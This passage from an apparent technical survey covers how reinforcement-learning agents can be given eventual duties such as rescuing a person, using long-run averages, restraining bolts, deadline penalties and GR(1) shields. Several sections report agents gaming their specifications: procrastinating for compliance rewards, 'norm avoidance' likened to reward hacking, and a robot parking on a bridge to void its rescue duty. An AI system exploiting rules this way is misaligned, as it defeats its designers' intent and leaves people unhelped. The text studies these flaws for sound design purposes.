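Across all ten environments, the new method was the fastest in three and tied in one, but it was slower than both older methods in the two largest. The reason to use it is therefore that it works without resets, not that it is faster. A penalty of 1 was enough in eight environments, but one needed 2 and another 150, which suggests that not knowing the threshold matters in practice. Kazemi and colleagues also checked the hand-tuned policies with a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of success from a full model. Someone training a robot in an unknown environment couldn't run this check.

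### Any finite delay is free

For a single rescue, a long-run average expresses the duty exactly. Suppose each step the person spends in the water has a cost of 1. If the robot rescues them after N steps, the average cost over the first T steps is N/T, which goes to zero as T grows. If it never rescues them, the average stays at 1. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability that the rescue never happens, and it is zero exactly when the robot rescues the person almost surely. A robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to abandon the person has an expected average cost of ½, so a limit of zero rules it out. No workable limit on the discounted cost could do this. Alur and colleagues use the reverse of this cost, a reward of 0 per step before the goal and 1 per step afterwards.

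The same calculation makes the robot indifferent between a rescue at step 10 and one at step ten million. After a billion steps the average costs are 0.00000001 and 0.01, and in the limit both are zero. This matches the duty, which requires only that the rescue happen eventually, but few designers would be happy with it.

Requiring an average cost of zero is too strict for the standing duty. If people fall in again one step after every rescue and each rescue takes nine steps, the average cost is 0.9, although the robot rescues everyone. A looser limit doesn't match the duty either, because if each person waits longer than the one before, the average cost can approach 1 even though every rescue happens. In a related result, Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine whose input is only labels such as w, and not the underlying states, can express GF ¬w as a long-run average in every environment.

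Kazemi and colleagues found a similar effect when they combined a duty with a job. They sought the highest possible average reward among policies that fulfil the duty. In their smallest example, the robot earns 1 per step at one place and has to visit another place infinitely often, and each visit takes two moves that earn nothing. If the robot works for k steps between visits, it averages k/(k + 2), so k = 1,998 gives 0.999. A robot that keeps increasing k averages exactly 1, the same as one that never makes a visit. Similarly, in the river example, a robot that rescues everyone but makes each person wait longer than the last can deliver as much, on average, as a robot that rescues nobody.

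Kazemi and colleagues train such policies by interrupting the robot's job at random. At each step, with a small probability β, the reward drops and stays low until the robot reaches an accepting transition. In all seven test cases, the trained policies fulfilled the duty with probability 1 and earned close to the best possible average reward. Kazemi and colleagues also show that letting β shrink towards zero while the robot is in service reaches the exact optimum. For a rescue robot, a designer should probably keep β fixed, because otherwise the waits between river checks can grow without limit. With β = 0.01, a call to check the river comes after 100 steps of work on average, and the robot gives up a few deliveries.

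## Agents penalised for breaking norms, and the need for a deadline

The schemes in the previous section reward a robot for doing its duty. A designer could instead penalise it for failing to, which is closer to how people enforce laws and other norms. Researchers at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) have built agents that learn this way, and most of them learned to meet their duties fairly reliably when there was a deadline. An eventual duty is harder to enforce with penalties, because there is never a moment when the robot has definitely failed and should be penalised.

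### Describing compliance in temporal logic

Logicians study norms with deontic logics, which have special operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. Existing methods for LTL could handle norms directly if LTL could express an obligation operator, but Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that it can't. Suppose there were an LTL formula O(p, q) that a trace satisfies exactly when it complies with the obligation "p is obligatory when q".

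1. Take an obligation that at least one trace complies with. This trace satisfies O(p, q).
2. The negation, ¬O(p, q), means that p is not obligatory when q. This is a permission, and since nobody can violate a permission, every trace complies with it.
3. The trace from step 1 therefore satisfies both O(p, q) and ¬O(p, q), which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that a trace complies with a norm exactly when it satisfies the norm's formula, for permissions as well as obligations. Someone who assumed this only for obligations could reject step 3. But the proof still shows that "complies with" behaves differently from "is true", since a trace can comply with both a norm and its negation.

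LTL can still describe the traces that comply with a norm. For "p is obligatory when q", these are the traces that satisfy G(q → p). The river formulas are descriptions of this kind. F rescued picks out the traces in which the person is eventually rescued, but it doesn't express that anyone has a duty to rescue them.

Neufeld and colleagues also wrote a program that produces such descriptions from a list of norms. It goes through every combination of labels that a state can have, such as "at a tree" and "carrying wood". For each combination, a theorem prover determines which obligations are in force, given any exceptions and priorities, and the program marks the state as bad if any of these obligations is unmet. The resulting formula requires the agent to always avoid bad states, and further "always" formulas rule out particular moves.

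This works because they treat every norm as a maintenance obligation, a duty to keep something true at every moment while the duty is in force. A trace violates such a duty exactly when it contains a bad state or a bad move, so the duty is a safety property. A duty to rescue someone eventually doesn't fit this scheme. If the designer marks every state with someone in the water as bad, the robot violates the norm as soon as someone falls in, however quickly it reacts. If the designer marks none of these states as bad, the robot can leave the person in the water forever without violating the norm.

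The program also has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when an agent breaks another obligation. An example is the duty to rescue in "Push nobody off the bridge, but if you do, pull them out." A formula that requires full compliance rules out all pushing, so the duty to rescue adds nothing. A weaker formula that accepts a push followed by a rescue makes the ban on pushing redundant.

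Neufeld and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a merchant collects wood and ore on the way to market. It must stay out of areas with bandits, but if it enters one, it must hand over its goods. If the merchant must comply fully, it can't leave home, because every route leads through a dangerous area. Under the weaker formula, its best path leads through two such areas, although it could have avoided the second. They worked out these paths by hand instead of training an agent. Giving each norm its own reward or penalty avoids the problem, because the agent can then lose points for the push and more if it leaves the person in the river.

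### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a component that gives a learning agent extra rewards when its behaviour satisfies certain formulas. The name comes from the *Star Wars* films, where a restraining bolt is a device that keeps a droid obedient.

The formulas are in LTLf, a version of LTL that uses the same operators on finite traces, which have a last step. F p means that p becomes true by the last step, G p means that p stays true through the last step, and X p is false at the last step because there is no next one. Every formula is therefore either true or false on a finite trace. For example, F rescued is false if the person is still in the water at the end.

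As in the automaton schemes of the previous section, a program translates each formula into an automaton that runs alongside the environment. Here the automaton is in an accepting state whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula, and the agent receives an extra reward at each such step. The agent can also observe the automaton's state. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that standard learning algorithms work on the environment and automaton combined.

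The agent doesn't need to understand the formula. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The bolt's formula requires the robot to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt needs information about the guests' ages and what they have already received, but the robot senses only where people and drinks are.

The standing duty to get people out of the water is G(w → F ¬w). A finite trace satisfies this formula exactly when nobody is in the water at its last step, so a bolt with this formula would reward every step at which the water is empty. This is the simplest of the automaton rewards from the previous section, which made the robot prefer the risky net to endless rescues.

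### Why rewarding compliance leads to delay

Most norms are conditional, and an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is false. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) point out in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that a restraining bolt that rewards compliance therefore also rewards the agent when no norm applies to it. In their experiments, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of these rewards and got stuck going in circles.

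Their worked example uses the merchant, which now earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it brings to market. A norm forbids it to cut wood, and the bolt pays r points for every step at which it complies. It starts in a dangerous area, γ is 0.9, and it has three options:

- It can obey the norm, collect only ore and reach the market.
- It can break the norm and collect wood as well.
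- It can stay where it is for 15 steps, trying in vain to escape, and then lose 50 points for the damage it has taken.

They calculate that obeying is better than breaking the norm only if r is above 103.1, and better than staying put only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r makes obeying better than both.

This calculation deducts only one step's reward for cutting wood, which is questionable. Once a trace violates an "always" formula, it violates it for good, so by the paper's own definition the merchant would also lose the reward at every later step. The lower limit then drops to about 22, and a reward of 40, for example, would work. The problem remains, though, if the merchant can stay in the dangerous area indefinitely, because the upper limit then drops to about 21.6 and again no reward works.

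A compliance reward would have a similar effect on a robot that must rescue people by sunset. Until sunset, the robot complies whether or not it sets off, so it earns the same reward for waiting as for rescuing.

### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reversed the bolt in 2024, so that each formula describes a violation and the agent loses points when the trace satisfies it. When no norm applies, the agent neither gains nor loses points. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose neglect necessarily leads to a sanction.

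They distinguish three kinds of obligation. Punctual obligations apply only at the moment their condition holds, while the other two last until a deadline d.

| Obligation | Violation formula | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: p whenever q | F(q ∧ ¬p) | Someone is on the bridge and the robot pushes them |
| Maintenance: from q on, keep p true until d | F(q ∧ (¬d U ¬p)) | After an alarm, the robot leaves the river bank before the all-clear |
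| Achievement: after q, bring about p at least once before d | F(q ∧ (¬p U d)) | Someone falls in, and the sun sets before the robot has pulled them out |

After each violation the automaton resets, so that the agent can lose points again for the next one.

The experiments trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes on each set of norms. In one test, it lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over its goods when bandits attacked. It handed over its goods in the first area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second. In another test, it lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if it wasn't carrying any yet, and it cut wood exactly once.

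The third test used an achievement obligation. The merchant lost 50 points if it hadn't reached the market by sundown, and it learned to take a shorter, less profitable route. Each test shows a single path on one small map, and the penalties were set by trial and error, so the tests are evidence that the method can work but not of how reliable it is.

A year later, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan used multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to calculate the penalties instead of setting them by trial and error. The designer ranks the norms. A program then finds the policies that are optimal for some choice of penalties and selects the one that does best on the highest-ranked norm, using lower-ranked norms to break ties. It then computes the smallest penalties that make this policy optimal. The resulting agent minimises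 the expected discounted number of violations, in order of rank.

In one test, the merchant's higher-ranked duty was to reach the market before sunset, and its lower-ranked duty was to avoid dangerous areas. The program set the penalty at 15.5 for breaking the first and 57.5 for breaking the second. A lower penalty was presumably enough for the first because the merchant also earns its usual reward for reaching the market.

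With only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. The robot that obeys the ban on pushing by standing still forever fails in the same way. With the sunset duty as well, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time, and avoided the second area even though that route offered more resources. Adding an obligation with a deadline therefore made the agent act. But computing these two penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, which rules the method out for much larger environments.

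### Eating a ghost before the score reaches 100

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) combined the penalties with neural networks to handle larger environments in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. Their version of the arcade game Pac-Man has 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets. Pac-Man earns 10 points per food pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses a point per step. Pac-Man normally loses 500 points and the game ends if he collides with a ghost, but for a while after eating a power pellet, he can eat the ghosts for 200 points each.

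One norm forbids the agent to eat any ghost. Another, an achievement obligation, requires it to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. These norms conflict, and the obligation takes priority.

Calculating exact penalties wasn't feasible, so they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points for each set of norms. They also gave up strict rankings, letting a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one. Under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose top priority is avoiding collisions would never leave the garage if no drive is completely free of risk. A rescue robot would need similar leeway if its top-ranked norm forbade pushing anyone and every trip across the bridge carried a small risk of a collision.

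The table shows results for two standard learning methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each row gives the average over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each.

| Norms in training | Method | Games in which Pac-Man missed the deadline | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% |
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
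| Eat a ghost in time | DQN | 12% | not reported | 82% |
| Eat a ghost in time | PPO | 6% | not reported | 83% |
| Eat a ghost in time, and eat no ghosts | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |
| Eat a ghost in time, and eat no ghosts | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |

The PPO agents handled the conflict well. They nearly always met the deadline and ate an average of about one ghost per game, the minimum needed to fulfil the obligation. The DQN agents often missed the deadline, ate hardly any ghosts and lost most of their games.

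Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of prepared features. With only the obligation to eat a ghost in time, these agents missed the deadline in 14% of games. When the ban on eating ghosts applied as well, training failed. They blame the delay between the agent's mistake and its penalty, which comes only when the score reaches 100. If a rescue deadline were thousands of steps away, the agent would presumably find it even harder to learn which mistake led to the penalty.

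The exact wording of a deadline also matters. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, so the score normally passes the 100-point deadline at the same step. Read literally, the violation formula counts an act at that step as late, so nearly every ghost would be eaten too late. The low violation rates suggest that the program treats these cases as on time.

A more general problem is that Pac-Man partly controls when its deadline arrives. If it stopped eating pellets, its score would never reach 100 and it would never break the obligation. Pac-Man has good reasons to keep eating, but a delivery robot that must rescue the person before its next delivery could avoid the rescue, without breaking the rule, by making no more deliveries. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls the gaming of norms "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking. A deadline that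 arrives whatever the agent does, such as sunset, is safer.

### Violations without a deadline

For a rescue by deadline d, the violation formula is F(w ∧ (¬rescued U d)). A designer who wants an eventual duty could try to remove the deadline in several ways:

- **Keep the formula, but let d never happen.** No finite trace can then satisfy ¬rescued U d, so the robot never loses any points. It learns to deliver parcels forever, just as it would without the norm.
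- **Replace the deadline with "never".** The formula becomes F(w ∧ G ¬rescued). On an infinite trace this describes the violation correctly, but no finite part of the trace can establish it. In LTLf, G covers only the steps up to the end of the trace so far, so the bolt would penalise the robot as soon as someone fell in, and again at each later step. This amounts to a price on every step in the water, which pushes the robot to hurry.
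- **Check the formula only when the episode ends.** The end of the episode then becomes an unstated deadline.

Because the duty to rescue is a liveness property, any penalty that depends only on the record so far will either never apply or sometimes apply to a robot that would have made the rescue later.

The last option has a deadline that is easy to overlook, which is the end of the episode. If an engineer shortens the training episodes from 1,000 steps to 100 to save time, the robot must make the rescue within 100 steps instead of 1,000. An agent that can influence when its episode ends also has a reason to prolong it, because discounting shrinks later penalties. The robot can therefore procrastinate again, even though it no longer receives any reward for complying.

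Planning ahead at run time doesn't solve the problem either. *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (Adam and Eiter, 2025) adds a planner to an already trained agent. At each step, the planner looks for a sequence of up to k actions that minimises norm violations, and among equally good sequences it prefers the actions that the agent ranks highest. This is useful if a new norm appears after training. But Adam and Eiter treat all norms as maintenance norms, and a sequence of k actions can't violate a duty that the robot could still fulfil afterwards. Even if they extended the method to deadlines, k would have to be large enough. If a rescue takes eight moves and the planner looks only five moves ahead, it detects that the robot will miss the deadline only when too few moves remain for the rescue.

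### Should every duty have a deadline?

If a penalty needs a deadline, the simplest solution is to give every duty one. This fits much of the literature on norms. Dignum and Kuiper (1997), in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, observe that an agent usually has to fulfil an obligation before a certain deadline or as soon as possible. Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, list deadlines, violations and sanctions among the terms organisations use to describe desired behaviour. The stranded person isn't an obvious exception either. They won't drown, but they surely want to get home, and few people would think a robot that rescued them after 30 years had done its duty.

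Deadlines also make duties much easier to enforce. A shield can ensure a rescue within a fixed number of steps if some strategy is certain to achieve it, and a robot can learn a duty of limited length from a limited number of samples.

A penalty at a deadline can also produce behaviour that no fixed reward for a rescue could. In the example from the previous section, a delivery earns 1 and takes 10 steps, and so does the rescue. With a fixed reward for the rescue, the robot either rescued the person first or never did. Suppose it instead loses c points if the person is still in the water after 100 steps. The rescue takes the time of one delivery, and because later rewards are discounted, the robot loses least by giving up the last delivery before the deadline. For any c above 1, it therefore makes nine deliveries and then rescues the person just in time. The designer doesn't have to choose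 c precisely, because a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect. If the outcome of a rescue attempt is uncertain, a higher penalty can make the robot set off earlier to leave a margin.

The main objection to a deadline is that somebody has to choose it. Suppose the robot has a one-in-ten chance of pulling the person out at each step once it starts trying. With a deadline of 10 steps, it fails about 35% of the time even if it starts immediately, so the duty is often impossible to fulfil. A deadline of 500 steps seems lax, because the robot can do nothing for 456 steps and still succeed 99% of the time.

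In the experiments, the deadlines were part of the norms. If people can drown, the deadline depends on how long they can survive in the river. If they can't, the designer has to weigh their discomfort against late parcels, which is a moral judgement. This is a reason to make the choice openly, but it isn't a strong argument against deadlines, because a designer who rewards the robot for a rescue or penalises waiting makes a similar judgement. That judgement is harder to see when it is contained in a discount factor than when it is stated as a deadline.

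A more serious problem is that a deadline can create a dilemma that an eventual duty would have avoided. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, give an example with pandemic rules:

- After a positive test, you must stay in quarantine until you test negative.
- If you are in quarantine when you test positive, you must report this before you test negative.
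- While you are breaking quarantine, you must not report that you are in quarantine.

You can put off the report for a while without breaking any rule. But if you wait until the deadline and have left quarantine by then, you are both obliged to report and forbidden to. A similar conflict can arise at the river. If someone is standing on the only bridge, a robot with an eventual duty can wait for them to move. A robot with a deadline may find someone there at its last chance to cross, and must then either risk pushing them in or miss the deadline. It might have avoided this choice by setting off earlier.

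In Soldà and colleagues' logic, an achievement obligation stays in force from one step to the next until the agent fulfils it or the deadline arrives, and only then does it count as fulfilled or violated. An act at the very step of the deadline is on time, unlike in the 2024 violation formula. If neither ever happens, the obligation remains in force forever, so the logic can represent a duty whose deadline never comes, but the agent never violates it. A rule can also cancel an obligation early, for instance because a passer-by has already pulled the person out.

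A designer also has to decide what happens when the robot misses the deadline. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) classifies deadlines partly by whether the obligation persists afterwards and whether missing the deadline brings a sanction. A duty to deliver a cake to a wedding lapses once the wedding is over, but a person in the water still needs help after the deadline. In Soldà and colleagues' logic, the original obligation ends at the deadline, but violating it can trigger a new one, such as a duty to pay a fine by the end of the month. The robot's new duty could be to call for human help.

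With restraining bolts, whether the robot still has a reason to attempt a rescue after missing a deadline depends on what triggers the duty. If the trigger is the moment when someone falls in, the automaton resets after the missed deadline and nothing triggers it again, so the robot has no further reason to go. If the trigger is that someone is in the water, the duty starts again immediately, and the robot faces another penalty at the next deadline. A deadline every 100 steps would therefore give the robot a reason to go for as long as anyone is in the water. But it would also penalise a robot that always takes 150 steps, even though that robot eventually rescues everyone.

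## A mine pump and a diver-rescue game: filters that keep the goal reachable

A robot that must eventually rescue someone can wait for the only bridge to clear, but waiting helps only if the bridge does clear at some point. Whether the robot can fulfil its duty therefore depends on what other people do. Georgescu and colleagues developed shields to keep liveness goals achievable. Their shields start from specifications that explicitly state such conditions as the bridge clearing, in a format called GR(1).

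### Assumptions and guarantees

GR(1) is short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". It is a fragment of LTL in which a specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system owes in return. Both sides can contain conditions on the start, rules for every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. Without the starting conditions, the formula is

(G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙᵉ) → (G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘˢ),

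where e marks the environment, s marks the system, ρ stands for the step-by-step rules and the Js are the conditions that must keep recurring.

For the river, the assumption could be GF clear ("the bridge is clear infinitely often") and the guarantees G ¬push and GF ¬w. A specification is realisable if the system has a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. This one is realisable if crossing takes a single move, but not without the assumption, because the environment could then block the bridge forever. A one-off duty such as F rescued also fits the format if the designer adds a flag that stays on once the person is out, and requires the flag to be on infinitely often.

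Engineers accept the restricted format because it makes synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy, much faster. Synthesis for full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For GR(1), *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives a bound proportional to nm|Σ|², where n and m are the numbers of recurring assumptions and guarantees and |Σ| is the number of possible combinations of variable values. This is polynomial in |Σ|, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles |Σ|, so the time is still exponential in the number of variables (*Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, 2024). Engineers also lose little expressive power in practice. According to *Spectra* (2019), which describes a widely used specification language and its tools, GR(1) covers most of the patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected.

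### The mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues' main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The environment controls the water level and the methane, and the system controls the pump. Running the pump when there is methane could cause an explosion. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

- **Guarantee:** G(highwater → X pump). If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
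- **Guarantee:** G(methane → X ¬pump). If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step.
- **Assumption:** If the pump runs for two steps in a row, the water is not high at the step after that.
- **Assumption:** G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). High water and methane never occur together.

They then add an eventual duty, that high water must always be cleared at some point. The system raises a flag whenever the water is high, and the new guarantee is GF ¬flag. They find that this makes the specification unrealisable, because methane could be present forever and so forbid pumping forever. To fix this, they add the assumption

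GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane),

which says that there are infinitely many methane-free windows of at least two steps. One step wouldn't be enough, because only two consecutive steps of pumping are certain to bring the water down.

Their explanation leaves out a step. If high water and methane never occur together, there is no methane when the water is high, so the pump has to run at the next step, and again at the one after if the water is still high. The water is therefore down within three steps without any further assumption. The new assumption becomes necessary once high water and methane can coincide, as they can in the experiment.

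### Repairing a broken assumption

If an assumption turns out to be false, the old shield guarantees nothing. In the mine, simultaneous high water and methane would require the pump to be both on and off at the next step. Georgescu and colleagues therefore rebuild the shield while the system is in use:

1. A checker compares every step with the assumptions. If one of them fails, it pauses the agent and passes on the record of what happened.
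2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they fit this record. In the simplest case, it deletes the broken assumption.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the original guarantees are still realisable. If they are, it builds a new shield from them.
4. If they aren't, the tool produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this with new counter-strategies until the specification is realisable.
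5. The tool computes the new winning region, and the agent continues with the new shield.

For the mine, this produces G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump). The pump must still respond to high water, but only when there is no methane.

Logic alone doesn't determine which guarantee to weaken or delete. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, work through a very similar pump. If a designer restores realisability only by deleting guarantees, there are two minimal solutions, one giving a controller that always pumps and the other a controller that never does. Weakening a guarantee preserves more of the intended behaviour than deleting it, but the designer could weaken either one. Protecting the methane rule depends on the judgement that an explosion is worse than a flood, much as Dargasz's robot depended on its judge to rank rescuing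 above not pushing.

The repair can also give up more than necessary, as Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel show for the older repair technique on which the shields are based. Their example is a controller that grants two devices access to a shared data bus, on the assumption that the bus is always active. After the bus has been inactive once, the older technique deletes both this assumption and the rule against granting access while the bus is inactive. Weakening "always active" to "active infinitely often" would have saved every guarantee, but the technique doesn't use weakenings of this kind. They are often the natural choice for eventual duties, since a bridge that is blocked today may be clear tomorrow.

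### What happened in the mine

The mine simulation penalized the agent for electricity use (at a changing price), for switching the pump, and for high water. Georgescu and colleagues trained DQN agents for 200,000 steps in a version where high water and methane never coincided, then tested them for 20 episodes in a version where they could. They repeated this with ten random seeds. A run succeeded if it satisfied both the methane rule and the repaired pump rule. The override rate is the share of steps at which the shield replaced the agent's action.

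| Controller or agent | Reward in the test | Success in the test | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% | – |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% | – |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% | – |
| DQN with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
| Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) | −780 | 1% | – |
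| PPO with a learned penalty weight | −691 | 1% | – |

The last two agents learn under a limit on expected cost. Both obeyed the rules in training but almost never in the test. The fixed shield let the agent's own action through whenever the original rules conflicted, and the agent then pumped despite the methane.

Only the adaptive shield and the fixed controller for the repaired specification succeeded, and the agent with the adaptive shield earned far more reward than that controller. This is good evidence that repairing the rules is better than keeping broken ones. The experiment didn't include a DQN agent whose shield used the repaired rules from the start, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by discovering the problem during operation.

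The success figure leaves out the duty to clear high water eventually, but in this example the duty follows from the other requirements. During a methane-free window, the repaired pump rule forces the pump to run for two steps if the water stays high, which lowers it. These windows keep coming because each methane episode in the simulation has a ¼ chance of ending at every step. The safety rule is therefore enough to fulfil the duty here, because it prescribes exactly when to pump. If the specification contained only the methane rule and the duty to clear the water eventually, the shield would let the agent leave the pump off forever, since there would always be another window.

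### Divers and oxygen

In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, shoots at enemies and has to surface for oxygen. Whenever a diver appears at one of four depths, the submarine must eventually reach that depth. Here, no safety rule supports this eventual duty. For safety, the submarine must never run out of oxygen.

The original specification assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step under water. In the test, it falls by two per step once it reaches 48 units. The adaptive shield detects this and weakens its assumption, which makes the specification unrealisable. The repair therefore removes the duties to rescue divers at the two greatest depths and keeps the other two duties, along with the oxygen limit.

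A rough calculation shows why. The divers are at depths of 24, 44, 68 and 92, and the submarine covers 4 units of depth per move, so the round trips take 12, 22, 34 and 46 moves. A full tank of 64 units originally lasts long enough for each trip. The weakened assumption allows oxygen to fall by two units at any step, so a full tank may last only 32 steps, which is too short for the two longest trips. In the test, however, the faster rate starts only at 48 units, so a full tank lasts 40 steps. On these numbers, the repair ruled out rescuing the third diver even though there was still enough oxygen to do it.

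Georgescu and colleagues trained PPO agents on the game's images for 10 million steps with five random seeds, and tested each for 20 episodes.

| Agent | Reward in training | Reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| PPO, simple shield that looks only at oxygen | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| PPO, shield from the original specification | 224 | 0 | 0% |
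| PPO, shield repaired in advance | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| PPO, adaptive shield | 225 | 59 | 100% |
| CPO | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| PPO with a learned penalty weight | 20 | 22 | 100% |

The repaired and adaptive shields rarely had to override the agent in the test. "Success" means only that the submarine never ran out of oxygen, so a submarine that never left the surface would score 100%. Georgescu and colleagues leave the divers out of this measure because reaching them is a liveness requirement, which they say "cannot be enforced". The rewards aren't much better for measuring rescues, because they also include points for shooting enemies, and the results don't include a count of rescued divers. The agents with the repaired and adaptive shields earned higher rewards than the two cautious cost-limited agents, although with five seeds the standard error for the adaptive shield is about 20 points.

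### Reachable but not enforced

Georgescu and colleagues are explicit about this limitation in their main result about the shield. If the environment keeps to the assumptions, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, upholds the safety rules, and intervenes only when the agent would otherwise leave the winning region. From every state the agent visits, some strategy can therefore still fulfil the liveness duties, but these are "strictly not enforced". (Elsewhere they write more broadly that the shield makes the run respect the guarantees, which is true only of the safety guarantees.)

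GR(1) synthesis produces a strategy, and a controller that follows it will fulfil the liveness duties if the assumptions hold. The shield discards this strategy and keeps only the winning region, which leaves the agent free to pursue rewards. In the mine, that freedom gained the agent about 250 points over the fixed controller. In Seaquest, it lets the submarine shoot sharks near the surface, come up for air and go back to shooting, without ever rescuing a waiting diver. The robot that delivered parcels forever on the nine-cell map had the same problem. The claim that liveness "cannot be enforced" is therefore true of this kind of shield, but not of controllers, or of shields that also push the agent towards its goal.

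The shield still helps when a mistake would be irreversible, as with the ditch on that map. During training, the Seaquest agent without a shield spent 26% of its time outside the winning region, where it was bound to run out of oxygen eventually.

### Assumptions that nobody can check

The repair starts when the checker detects that an assumption has failed. It can detect a violation of "high water and methane never occur together", but not of "methane-free windows keep recurring". The second assumption is a liveness property, like the duty that depends on it, so no finite record can refute it.

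Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge this. Their checker can issue a warning when there has been no window for a long time, but the warning doesn't immediately trigger a repair. In their simulation, a designer could choose a sensible threshold, because only about one methane episode in a thousand lasts more than 24 steps. In a real mine, the probabilities may be unknown, and any threshold amounts to a deadline for the environment.

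This also makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose the person has been in the river for a month and the bridge has been blocked the whole time. So far, the robot hasn't broken its duty and the people on the bridge haven't broken the assumption. If the bridge stays blocked forever, the specification is satisfied, because an implication with a false assumption is true.

### Fulfilling the specification by defeating the assumption

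A system may even be able to make the assumption false. If "clear" means that nothing is on the bridge, including the robot, the robot can park there so that the bridge is never clear again, and it no longer has to rescue anyone. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools often produce strategies like this. They propose an algorithm that accepts only strategies under which the environment can always fulfil its liveness assumptions. It has the same worst-case time complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

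Eventual duties are particularly vulnerable to this because synthesis tools commonly use a stricter reading than the plain implication. Under that reading, the system must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. A false "infinitely often" assumption therefore releases the system only from its "infinitely often" duties, so the parked robot still may not push anyone.

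Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, found the problem in software that synthesises supervisors for robots. A supervisor chooses the robot's next action, such as driving, grabbing or placing an item, and the environment decides whether the action succeeds. In one simulated task, the robot had to fetch butter and bread from a kitchen and put them on a dining table. If every attempt to drive can fail forever, no supervisor can guarantee this, so the specification needs some assumption about success. Conner and colleagues tried several versions:

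- **Infinitely often, either the robot is not trying to drive or its attempt succeeds.** The robot has to log each failure before it can try again. While it is logging, it isn't trying to drive, so the assumption holds even if every attempt fails. The specification is unrealisable.
- **Infinitely often, either no drive is pending or the drive succeeds.** A drive is pending from the first attempt until one succeeds, including while the robot is logging a failure. The specification is now realisable, but the robot can try once, fail, and never try again. The drive then stays pending and can't succeed, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to deliver anything.

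In all 44 trials, the tool produced a supervisor for the version with pending drives, and every supervisor could enter a trap, a group of states with no way out and no path to the finished task. In one trap, the robot kept trying to put items down and never drove again. The 44 trials used the same task with different encodings and orderings of the variables, so they are not independent evidence. But the same kind of trap appeared when Conner and colleagues added closed doors to the task, and in a specification for a quadcopter. It didn't appear in two smaller examples, a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle, although their specifications had the same flaw.

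Conner and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a duty to keep retrying pending actions, but the supervisor for the delivery task didn't change. The new duty was also an "infinitely often" guarantee, so the false assumption released the robot from it too.

They recommend dropping the assumption and weakening the duty to require that, infinitely often, either the task is finished or an attempt has just failed. The robot then has to finish if only finitely many attempts fail. All the supervisors they built this way passed an audit that looks for traps. The weakened duty more accurately reflects what the robot can promise, but it may excuse too much. A robot that fails once a day, forever, satisfies it without ever finishing, even if all its other attempts succeed. The audit doesn't rule this out, because it checks only that a path to the goal exists, not that the robot takes it.

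Conner and colleagues also use an existing test that can find the flaw before synthesis. The test removes the system's own rules and gives the system an impossible duty. If the system can still win, it must be able to make an assumption fail. The test flagged every specification that led to a trap, but it also flagged some that produced usable supervisors.

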